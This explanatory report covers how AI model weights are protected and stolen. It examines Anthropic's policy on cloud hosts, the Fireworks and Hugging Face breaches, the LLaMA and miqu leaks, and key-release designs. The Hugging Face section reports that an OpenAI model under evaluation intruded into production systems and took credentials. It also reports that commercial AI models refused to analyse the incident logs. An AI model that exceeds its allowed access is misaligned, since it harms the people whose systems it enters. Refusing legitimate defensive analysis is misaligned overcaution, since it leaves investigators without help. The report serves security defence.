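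At the time, the policy's main requirements for weights were in its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. For a model that needed this standard, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target.

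The ASL-3 standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic revised the policy to exclude two more threats, "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. It classed the risk from other insiders as "basic" and still promised robust controls against it. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders generally, so after the revision ASL-3 was weaker than SL3 on this point.

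### The argument that a host could take the weights

Habryka quoted the list of attackers from Anthropic's policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams that work for Anthropic's hosts. Whether some other exclusion covers the hosts is open to interpretation. Habryka thought the exclusion of about ten powerful non-state groups did not, because a host would not need unknown flaws to access its own machines, and because he doubted that Amazon and Google would fit on so short a list.

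His reasons are not very convincing. The exclusion depends on what a group is capable of, not on the method it uses in a given attack. Google's well-known Project Zero team looks for flaws that nobody else has found, and few private organisations have more money or technical skill than these three companies. Anthropic might have had a better defence in this clause than in the insider clause its staff chose.

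Habryka then argued that copies of Claude sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The documentation supports his central point for Amazon and Google, that they run the model themselves. He inferred the number of data centres from lists of regions, which can't establish it. He also inferred that the buildings lack the extra precautions of government clouds. He was probably wrong about Microsoft when he wrote, because Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure during the preview. This also undermines his postscript, where he guessed that the new partnership had exposed the weights to many more attackers because Microsoft's data centres had a reputation for weaker security. By mid-2026, however, copies of some Claude models were running in Azure.

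Habryka next argued that a senior executive at a host could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy to a machine it controlled when the service started up another server. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof door records in these buildings. Even if it did, he argued, Anthropic could hardly check that the host had told the truth about where the servers were and what the cameras covered. He inferred all this from how data centres usually work. Amazon's manual gives his argument some support, because it says that a model's owner cannot enter the accounts that hold the model, which would make it hard for the owner to detect misuse by the host's staff.

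Finally, he argued that a competent team with physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. He cited the paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and he took its timing as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not yet meet them. This evidence is indirect, because a company may publish a design it has already begun to use, and Anthropic's contracts with its hosts are not public. Laboratory experiments on reading a server's memory are a better test of his premise.

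If all four steps hold, Anthropic was breaking its own policy. Habryka had sent Anthropic much the same argument a month or two earlier. His complaint was that Anthropic should follow its published commitments as written. He did not consider the hosting arrangement especially reckless, and he wrote that he was unsure whether strong security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### The replies and the meaning of "insider"

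Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote in a comment on the post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds. He said it had made no exception for the partnerships Habryka named, but that he could not discuss specific partners.

This statement was clear, but it did not settle whether the protections would stop a host. Habryka asked Clinton directly whether he was confident that none of the three companies could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. Clinton replied briefly that the May revision dealt with the concern, and made some further remarks off the record. So the public defence was now that Anthropic had never promised to withstand such an attack, rather than that it could.

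Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, took the same position at more length. He wrote that the May revision put the threat outside the policy's scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies, and cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that he thought supported this. He also gave a practical reason for treating everyone with authorised access as one group, whoever employs them. It is hard to protect anything from such people, and companies already have good reasons to keep their number small and vet them.

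Habryka thought "insider" clearly meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He reported discussing the question with between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and said that nobody outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He put the chance that a neutral judge would side with him at 75%. He also posted an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini, which agreed with him. That agreement is weak evidence, but the answer pointed to a relevant passage in the policy, which separately required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment that might have different safeguards. A separate requirement for partners would be odd if Anthropic had regarded their staff simply as insiders.

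The definitions that Habryka quoted separate two kinds of insider by their access to "systems that process model weights", but leave "insider" itself undefined. RAND's usage is also unclear. One participant searched its report and found a reference to insider threats "e.g., company employees", which suggests that others could count too, although nearly every other passage on the subject mentioned only employees.

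The choice of meaning affects how many people the standard leaves out. Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. These figures are his impressions, and neither Anthropic nor its hosts have published a count. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to fewer people still, in the low tens.

Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected more people to have it inside Anthropic than at the partners. Habryka replied that what mattered was how many people could physically reach the machines or log in to them, whether or not they were authorised, because a thief acts without permission. The policy's wording supports Habryka's view, because it refers to access to the systems, not to the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been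 thinking of authorised access to the weights, and said that he had asked around but still did not know why the policy was worded differently.

That concession weakened his defence. If an insider is anyone who can get at the machines, Anthropic's promise leaves out the hosts' executives and technicians, but it also leaves out a great many other people, and so protects against much less than most readers assumed. If an insider must have authorised access to the weights, the promise leaves out few people and covers theft by a host's executive who lacks that access. Whether Anthropic kept the promise then depends on how hard such a theft would be. Karnofsky guessed that theft would be quite difficult for someone who could log in to the same machines but had no authorised access to the weights, though he was not confident.

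He also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat theft or other improper use of its weights as a security incident, even if the standard does not cover the attacker. Someone may have permission to run a model but not to copy it elsewhere, and good controls can enforce that limit.

The same discussion included a more general problem with excluding insiders from a standard. Organised criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, so a standard that offers little protection against misuse of the accounts that can reach the weights also offers less against outsiders who take them over.

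Habryka preferred that Anthropic write an explicit exception for major cloud providers into the policy. Otherwise, he suggested, it could use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the word. He thought it reasonable for Anthropic not to try to stop its largest US competitors, as long as it said so.

### Would a host try, and could it succeed?

Karnofsky did not believe that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable than it was then. He worried most about individuals and small groups of terrorists. He thought that keeping out most opportunistic thieves was enough for models of that period.

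Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He offered no data for either figure. The 6% is not the probability of a theft, since an attempt could fail.

The 6% is a guess, but it illustrates how this threat, unlike the others, grows with the number of companies hosting the weights rather than the number of data centres. If the three companies were equally likely to try and decided independently, each would have about a 2% chance of trying. A similar fourth host would raise the chance that at least one tries to nearly 8%. Another region with an existing host would add almost nothing, because an executive who wants the weights needs only one data centre and can already choose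 among several.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, found the idea absurd. He wrote that such a theft would be a felony, and that prison for executives and permanent damage to the company would far outweigh any possible gain. Habryka answered that executives under pressure sometimes commit crimes, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He asked readers to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights would add ten percentage points to its chance of having it, and that the risk of getting caught was under 10%.

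On those assumptions, the expected gain is 3% of the company's value (a tenth of 30%). With a 10% risk of getting caught, exposure would have to cost the company 30% of its value to cancel the gain. If the risk were 50%, a loss of 6% would be enough. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on detection, and so on logs that a host could not secretly alter. The calculation leaves out prison, which executives would weigh separately from the share price.

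Another commenter disputed that physical access is enough to steal weights. AWS's servers use a design called the Nitro System, whose hardware gives no employee a way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. On this view, physical access to a server doesn't help someone read what it is processing. The reply was that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a moderately skilled team could probably read unencrypted weights from a typical rack running Claude.

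The two sides were partly discussing different attackers. Controls like Nitro's protect customers against an employee who breaks the host's rules, while Habryka was describing an attack by the host itself, on an executive's orders. A host that designs its own servers and writes their internal software could in principle change both, although many engineers would have to cooperate or fail to notice, and any of them might report it. A review that finds no way in for an individual employee is therefore strong evidence against an attack by a rogue employee, but much weaker evidence against one by the host.

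### After version 3 of the policy

During the exchange, Karnofsky promised to press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. He had also come to doubt that the policy should include such specific detail, since it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most. Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, separates what Anthropic intends to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and provides for regular public reports on risk.

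Whether Anthropic breached version 2.2 now matters mainly for deciding how far to trust such policies. The risk that a host steals the weights does not depend on a policy's wording. Karnofsky discounted that risk mainly because he doubted that executives would approve a theft while AI remained near its 2025 level. That reason is now weaker, because the value of a frontier model to a competitor has probably risen since then, along with the models' capabilities.

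Anthropic, rather than the host, now operates Claude in some services on all three clouds. This should leave fewer of the host's staff with a legitimate reason to log in to the machines, and should let Anthropic keep its own records of what happens on them. The host still owns the building and the hardware, so this protects the weights better against a curious administrator than against an executive with a team of engineers.

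In November 2026 Amazon and Google both offered Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5.2 and, to a limited set of customers, Mythos 5.2, through services that they operate themselves. Microsoft's Foundry offered 18 Claude models, but only seven of them in the version hosted on Azure, all from the less powerful Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families. It offered Fable and Mythos models only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic gives no reason for the difference, which may have more to do with the supply of chips than with security. A thief who wanted to steal the best Claude model from a host's own service would have to target Amazon or Google, where Anthropic relies most on the host to protect the model.

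## Break-ins and leaks where others held the weights

Nobody has reported a large cloud company taking a customer's model, the kind of theft Habryka worried about. But intruders have broken into smaller companies that hold models for others. The best-documented case is Fireworks AI, a US company that runs open models (those whose weights anyone can download) for other businesses. Attackers got into its systems twice in October 2026. At the time it had over 10,000 customers, and investors had valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

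Fireworks runs public models, which a thief has no reason to steal. But customers also use Fireworks to train versions of these models on their own data, and can keep the resulting weights private. Fireworks hosts weights for those customers, as Amazon does for Anthropic.

### The Fireworks breaches by date

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had used them to read the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. The settings included keys and tokens that let customers' programs log in to other services. Fireworks began notifying customers on 7 October (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*) and published a bulletin two days later. It wrote that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. David (2026) compared the company's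 bulletins in *Fireworks AI Breach* and found that by mid-November it had still not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

The second break-in began at an outside cloud provider where Fireworks kept some research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the attacker went through it to reach Fireworks' machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the day it happened and has seen no successful entry to its customer-facing systems since 25 October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal carried, that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

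Fireworks published a fuller account on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It said the breach had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". A month earlier, it had said it had no evidence that anyone had touched a customer's model or dataset. That may well have been accurate at the time, since investigators in the first days of a breach have looked at very little. But owners who keep weights with a breached host should treat early reassurances as provisional.

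### Which models, and whether any was whole

The phrase about incomplete models refers to the first breach, in which credentials were misused. Claims Journal explicitly ties it to that early October incident. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), whose author read the November bulletin, gives the findings in the same order, with the incomplete models before the break-in at the cloud provider. Other reports are less clear. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists the stolen material from both incidents together. The second breach could also have exposed weights, because development machines are a likely place to find incomplete models.

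Fireworks has not reported the loss of any complete model. Bot Mutiny reports that the company found no impact on its inference service, which runs finished models to answer requests, or on two other products. Its investigation was still open in November, and 杨 notes that it might find more.

Fireworks's word "incomplete" could mean that parts of the model were missing or that its training had not finished. The two Chinese-language reports differ on this point. 林 describes the weights as having parts missing, while 杨 describes them as unfinished. Missing parts would be more reassuring, because a large model usually takes up several files, and a thief with only some of them lacks whole layers and can't run the model. Training software saves the whole model at intervals, so an unfinished copy from near the end of training would run normally and perform almost as well as the final version.

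Many companies customise an open model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights alone. An adapter is useless without the original model, so it might count as incomplete, but anyone can download the original. An adapter is also often less than a hundredth of the original's size, so a thief could copy it in seconds. Fireworks has not said publicly which of these its investigators found.

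### Customer, host and the host's supplier

Three customers have described how the breaches affected them. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* that Uber confirmed its drivers were affected. The coding company Cursor described its losses in *An update on our recent security incident*, and Notion (2026), which makes software for notes and documents, published a dated list of what Fireworks had told it. None of the three reported losing model weights, but the attackers could have reached weights by the same routes as easily as other files.

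| Customer | What the attacker reached | How the customer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Driver's licence images in cloud storage that Uber had set up for its supplier | The supplier told it on 9 October, two days after the attacker got in |
| Cursor | Records of coding sessions in storage shared with Fireworks, then internal tools and archived source code | Its own monitoring picked up the activity |
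| Notion | Chat transcripts that Fireworks had been analysing | Fireworks told it about test data on 2 November and possible customer data on 6 November |

The attacker entered Uber's storage on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it. Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). An alarm triggered by failed logins or unknown users will miss a thief who logs in as the host. To catch one, the customer has to know how the host normally uses the storage and notice a change, such as unusually heavy reading or a connection from an unfamiliar location.

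Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage area that Fireworks could read but not change. The attacker obtained the key and used it to copy data from the storage area. Read-only access prevents tampering but not theft, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Some of the records contained passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove, which let the attacker into other systems. On 29 October he used another stolen credential to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and as many as 5,000 users may have received it.

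Cursor's monitoring detected the intruder, but Cursor does not say when, and it deactivated the key only afterwards. Where possible, it has since restricted which networks suppliers' credentials can be used from. With this restriction, a thief could not use a stolen key from his own computer, but he could still use it from inside the supplier's network.

Notion cut its connection to Fireworks by the morning after the first warning and deleted its data there the following day, 4 November, but the attackers had already copied the data. On 6 November Notion learned that the stolen data might include customers' conversations, and on 8 November Fireworks confirmed which dataset had been taken. Even a customer that responds to a warning within hours can't prevent the theft if the warning comes days or weeks after it.

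These cases also show the limits of counting sites. An owner that places weights with one host may think of this as one extra site. But the host has suppliers, and Fireworks' cloud provider gave an attacker a way in that Fireworks' customers had probably never considered. Suppose that in a given year the owner, the host and the host's supplier each have a 2% chance of a breach that exposes the weights, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them exposes the weights is:

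1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 5.9%

The owner can reduce its own 2% risk directly and can write requirements for the host into a contract, but it may not even know the supplier's name. These percentages are invented, and many break-ins at a supplier would never reach the weights. But a host that rents machines from a second company adds that company's staff and accounts to the attack surface, along with any machines it uses only for experiments.

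The stolen credentials, by contrast, gave the attacker access to many customers' accounts, so they were a shared weakness in the earlier formula's sense. A customer with copies in ten of Fireworks' data centres would have been no worse off than a customer with a copy in one.

### What the attackers wanted

Fireworks linked the attacks to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. Buyers send requests through the stolen account, and the victim pays for the computing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the trade. According to Greig, Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at one victim, and up to $1 million in total at others before they shut the thieves out.

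Criminals of this kind have little use for weights, because a stolen account comes with chips to run the model on, whereas someone who steals the weights has to find and pay for their own. The attackers may have reached Fireworks' incomplete models by accident while looking for keys. If so, the breach is poor evidence of how much a determined weight thief could have taken with the same access. An intelligence service would have ignored the billing records and valued the weights, which keep working after the victim changes every password.

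### Hugging Face and 17,000 logged events

Hugging Face runs the largest public library of AI models and also stores private ones for paying customers. In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder took cloud and cluster credentials, moved through several internal clusters, and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The intruder was an OpenAI model under evaluation. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its model was responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*).

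The July disclosure doesn't mention private models, so it neither confirms nor rules out that the intruder saw private weights. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but that doesn't show whether the intruder copied private ones. On 16 July it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's or partner's data. Two weeks later, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the intruder had reached four accounts. Fireworks said more about whether private weights were exposed, but only in its second bulletin.

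Hugging Face did better than Fireworks' customers at finding out what had happened. It uses a language model to search its security records for signs of trouble, and it detected the intrusion from several such signs together. It then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which let it put the events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy actions. This took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that it would normally have taken days.

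Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial AI models, which refused to analyse them because they were full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A host that plans to use AI to investigate a theft of weights should test beforehand that the model will analyse such logs.

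The logs were less useful for identifying the attacker. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it knew that an automated system had carried out the attack but not which model was behind it. The victim of an ordinary theft might never find out. In this case, OpenAI, whose models were involved, could compare what it knew with Hugging Face. By 29 July, OpenAI (2026) was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what its models had done on both companies' networks.

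Speed is a more serious limitation, because reconstructing the attack took hours and a thief with a fast link needs only minutes to copy a model. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alerts were slower over that July weekend. Even a few minutes' warning leaves little time to stop a copy at full speed, so an alarm is much more useful at a site that also limits how fast data can leave.

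The intruder may also have been unusually easy to spot. Researchers whom Constantin cites considered the attack noisy and stoppable. A patient spy who used valid credentials and took one action a day would leave far fewer traces to connect.

### LLaMA and miqu

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta never publicly named the source, but it had sent the weights only to approved applicants, so the leak almost certainly came from one of them or from someone who got the files through them.

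Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. Within weeks, programmers were running the smaller models on laptops. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The second leak involved Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral then offered only as a paid service. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

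The leaked copy had 70 billion parameters, stored with less precision than the original to save space. The model would take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Most of the compressed versions that circulated were about a third of that size or smaller, so they could cross a 10 Gbit/s link in under 40 seconds. The model lost some quality in compression but was still good enough for users to recognise whose it was.

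Mensch also said the copy had a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets the owner recognise its own model. A watermark that differs for each recipient can identify who leaked a file, though Mensch did not say whether this one had. Such a watermark may be more useful than an access log for leaks of this kind, because Meta's and Mistral's logs would have recorded an approved person downloading the file. Neither company could see what he did with it afterwards on other machines.

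In both cases the number of people with a readable copy mattered more than the number of data centres. The formula for independent sites also applies to people. If a developer gives its weights to 1,000 recipients, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Cloud hosting avoids most of this risk, because customers send requests and never receive the file. Hosting the weights in a few dozen well-run cloud regions could easily be safer than giving them to customers.

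### The record up to December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no leading developer of closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had publicly confirmed the theft of any of its models' weights. The confirmed cases involve less powerful models or only parts of models.

| Date | Company | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Complete private image-generation models | A break-in at its code repositories |
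| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA, complete | An approved recipient, most likely |
| January 2024 | Mistral | An older model, complete but compressed | A customer's employee |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Incomplete models of some customers | Misused internal credentials |

The clearest example of outsiders breaking in and taking complete private weights is the theft from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. The files soon circulated as a public download. In the Fireworks case, the public record shows that the intruder reached the weights, but not that he kept a copy.

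This short list is weak evidence of how often thefts happen. The public learned about NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu because someone put the files online, but a spy or a competitor would keep stolen weights secret.

Companies can also keep a break-in quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public, which found out more than a year later from a newspaper report in July 2024. According to the report, the hacker did not reach the systems that held the models.

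### Why the cases give no rate per site

Each of these incidents proves that a route exists. Estimating p, the yearly chance of theft at one site, would require dividing the number of thefts by the number of site-years (ten sites observed for two years make twenty). Neither number is known. The count of thefts omits any that went undetected. Companies don't publish how many sites hold their weights, and hosts have no reason to report a year without a break-in.

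Even a perfect count of site-years would leave a wide range of possibilities. Let d be the chance that a theft, if it happens, becomes known. The chance of hearing about no thefts in N site-years is:

(1 − dp)ᴺ

This falls to 5% when dp is about 3/N, so statisticians would treat 3/(dN) as a rough upper limit on p. Suppose that leading closed models had gone 1,000 site-years without a known theft. If every theft became known, p could be as high as 0.3%, and an owner with fifty sites would face a yearly risk of up to 14%. With the same record, if only one theft in ten became known, p could be as high as 3%, and that owner's yearly risk could reach 78%.

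The figure of 1,000 site-years is made up, and the calculation wrongly treats sites as independent and equally attractive to attackers. Attackers also improve, so quiet years before 2026 are weak evidence about later ones.

An owner can do more about d, the chance that it notices a theft, than about the missing history. Its testers can copy a dummy file, as large as the real model, out of a host's site and see whether anyone raises an alarm. If such tests showed that the owner would notice half of all thefts instead of a tenth, then 1,000 site-years with no detected theft would lower the upper limit on p, the yearly chance of theft at a site, from 3% to 0.6%. The host would have to agree to the test, and preferably not tell the staff on duty.

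## Encrypting weights until they reach the chip

The Fireworks intruders logged in with valid credentials, and a system that checks only the password will give files to a thief who has it. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design that checks the server instead of the person. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key service releases the key only to a server that can prove which hardware and software it is running, so no employee has to hold the key.

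The design assumes that the attacker controls every machine, network and storage area outside the TEE, whether as a hacker who broke in or as the host that owns them. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the paper, Anthropic described its own system as an early sketch and said it was too soon to predict which features would come of it. Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.

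### Why encrypted storage is not enough

Disk encryption protects the data on a server that is switched off. It would have kept the Chicago robbers from reading the data on the equipment they carried off, as long as the key was not on the same machine. But the operating system has to unlock the disk before the server can run the model, and it then decrypts the weights for any program with permission to read them, including one run by an intruder with administrator rights.

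Encrypting the file separately protects the weights only until the serving program decrypts them, because an administrator of an ordinary server can then read them in memory. The confidential design therefore decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### One server start-up in order

At start-up, a program belonging to the host launches the TEE, fetches the encrypted weights from regional storage and passes them in. Someone who copies the file from storage or taps the network gets unreadable data. The owner still has to trust the cipher and whoever encrypted the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep the encrypted file until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. A model that is several years old is of little use to a commercial rival, but it may still be dangerous if it can help make weapons.

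The server then has to prove what hardware it has and what software it is running. As it boots, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software does. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, and the hardware signs the hashes together with that number. According to Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer, and the verifier also rejects unexpected firmware and disabled security features. The signing key in an Nvidia accelerator is fused into the chip at manufacture, so software cannot read it.

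This check stops an administrator who swaps in an altered serving program that writes the weights to disk. The owner must still trust the chip makers and the people who wrote and built the approved software, because flawed software passes the check if it is the approved version. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists weaknesses in the application among the things Nvidia's design does not cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the owner and the host each compile the same source code and compare the results, so that neither can add anything unnoticed.

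They also describe an attack in which someone starts an old, approved version with a known flaw and uses it to get the key. The defence is to remove old versions from the approved list promptly. This is harder with fifty sites than with one, because removing a version locks out every site that has not yet updated.

The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in the key service. The server sends the encrypted data key along with its proof, which includes a public key that the TEE has just generated. If the proof is valid, the service decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it with that public key and sends it back. Only the TEE can decrypt the reply, so the host's staff can relay it but not read it. A thief with a stolen password can't get the data key from a laptop, because the laptop fails the check. The owner must still trust whoever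 can change the key service's rules.

The trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. Because the decryption happens inside the TEE, the host's administrator can't read the weights in main memory. If the accelerator has its own protected mode, the weights travel to it encrypted. Otherwise, the TEE can take exclusive control of the accelerator, but the weights travel unencrypted. Either way, the owner depends on the chips to keep their contents secret, even from people with physical access to the chips.

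Anthropic departed from the full design at this point because it found that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. It put a small decryption program, the trusted loader, in a separate virtual machine, and relied on its hosts to secure the building and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. Most of Anthropic's serving software changes often and stays outside the loader, so an intruder who breaks into that software cannot read the weights. A host could still take the weights because it controls the hypervisor, so the version Anthropic described in 2025 did not settle the argument over what hosts can reach.

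Finally, the key service logs the release. The log alone can't stop an insider from making the service release a key he should not have, but it can expose him if someone else keeps the log.

### Where the key service runs

The easiest choice is the host's own key service, which may already be able to check the host's TEEs. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host then has physical and network access to the key service and could bypass its rules. The owner can avoid this risk by running a key service on its own machines, but it then has to build the service securely and connect it to every site over an outside network.

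The service can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. Running the service there is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

Running its own key service also lets an owner with several hosts cover all of them with one set of rules and one log. But the service becomes a shared weakness, the q of the earlier formula. An attacker who takes it over can approve their own software and get the key to any copy whose encrypted file they can reach.

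### What an HSM does and does not protect

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write about key management systems without specifying a hardware security module (HSM), but commercial versions often include one. Fortanix (2025), a security company that works with Nvidia, advertises "HSM-gated key release". Nvidia's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* assigns the release of keys to a key management system or HSM.

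An HSM cannot hold a terabyte of weights, and decrypting them through one would be far too slow. Amazon's key service, for example, accepts at most 4 kilobytes per direct encryption request, so a terabyte would take about 244 million requests. The HSM therefore keeps only the master key and uses it to decrypt the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. The HSM then sends the decrypted data key to the server.

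From that moment, both the data key and the readable weights are in the server's memory, where the HSM can't protect them. The HSM does prevent theft of the master key, which would decrypt every data key encrypted with it. Without the master key, a thief has to send requests to the HSM, and the owner can refuse, count and record them.

### Limiting the damage from one site

A thief needs both a data key and the encrypted file it opens. If all sites use the same data key, a key stolen in one place opens a file stolen in another. Suppose that each of fifty sites has a 1% yearly chance of leaking its key and, independently, a 5% chance of losing its encrypted file. The chance that at least one key and one file get out, from any sites, is:

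(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)(1 − 0.95⁵⁰) = 36%

If each site has its own data key, the thief needs both from the same site:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)⁵⁰ = 2.5%

The percentages are invented. In practice the gain is smaller, because an intruder who gets one often gets the other. Separate keys also let the owner cut off a suspect site without interrupting the other 49. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies with one key.

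Short key lifetimes give limited protection, because a key can always open the file it was made for. An owner can re-encrypt the stored file with a new key every month, for example, and delete the old version. A key that leaked in January then opens nothing left in storage in February, but it still opens a copy that someone took in January. Re-encryption takes little computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the limit for one processor core at about 13.9 GB a second with a common cipher, or 72 seconds for a terabyte. Sending the new terabyte to each of fifty sites takes more effort.

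The server's permission to hold the weights can also expire. Attestation usually happens only once, at start-up, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A server that passed in January may still hold the weights in March, even if someone found a serious flaw in its firmware in February. An owner could have the trusted software erase the weights once a day and apply for the key again. If reloading took 320 seconds, as on Huawei's system, each server would lose about 0.4% of its working time.

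For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs it. This suits a model that starts up a few times a month, but a popular model needs servers to start at all hours as demand changes, so its key service would hardly ever be offline.

Nobody could approve each of those start-ups by hand either, so two-person approval should apply to changes to the rules. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs access ask a coworker for it, with a reason and a time limit. Applied to the key service, this would stop a thief who takes over one administrator's account from giving himself permission to decrypt. If ten administrators each have a 2% yearly chance of losing control of their account, a thief has an 18% chance of getting at least one account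 in a year, but only a 1.6% chance of getting at least two. The second figure is too low in practice because attackers often trick several colleagues with the same message. Two-person approval also adds no protection if the coworker approves every request without reading it.

### What the access log should contain

Nvidia specifies that a log should record the result of each attempt to get a key (release, denial or error), along with the key's identity, a request number and the version of the rules in force. The log should leave out the keys themselves, the model data and users' prompts, so that a stolen log does not expose them.

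To investigate a theft, an owner would also want a record of the time, the site, the model version, the individual chips and the hashes of the software they were running. Denials are worth logging because a run of them may mean that someone is testing altered software. The log also has to include changes to the rules and who approved them. If a thief briefly loosens the rules and then restores them, the release will look properly authorised, and only the record of the change would reveal what happened.

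Habryka argued that an executive at one of Anthropic's hosts could alter the records of a theft by his own company. If the owner of the weights runs the key service, the owner's machine writes the log, and nobody can get a key without going through that machine. An owner that has to use the host's key service can at least have each log entry copied to its own systems immediately. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. These measures reveal later tampering, but not an entry that the host never wrote.

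The log records only the release of the key, so a server that runs for three months may produce a single entry. If a thief reads the server's memory during that time, or uses a leaked data key on his own computer, the log won't record it.

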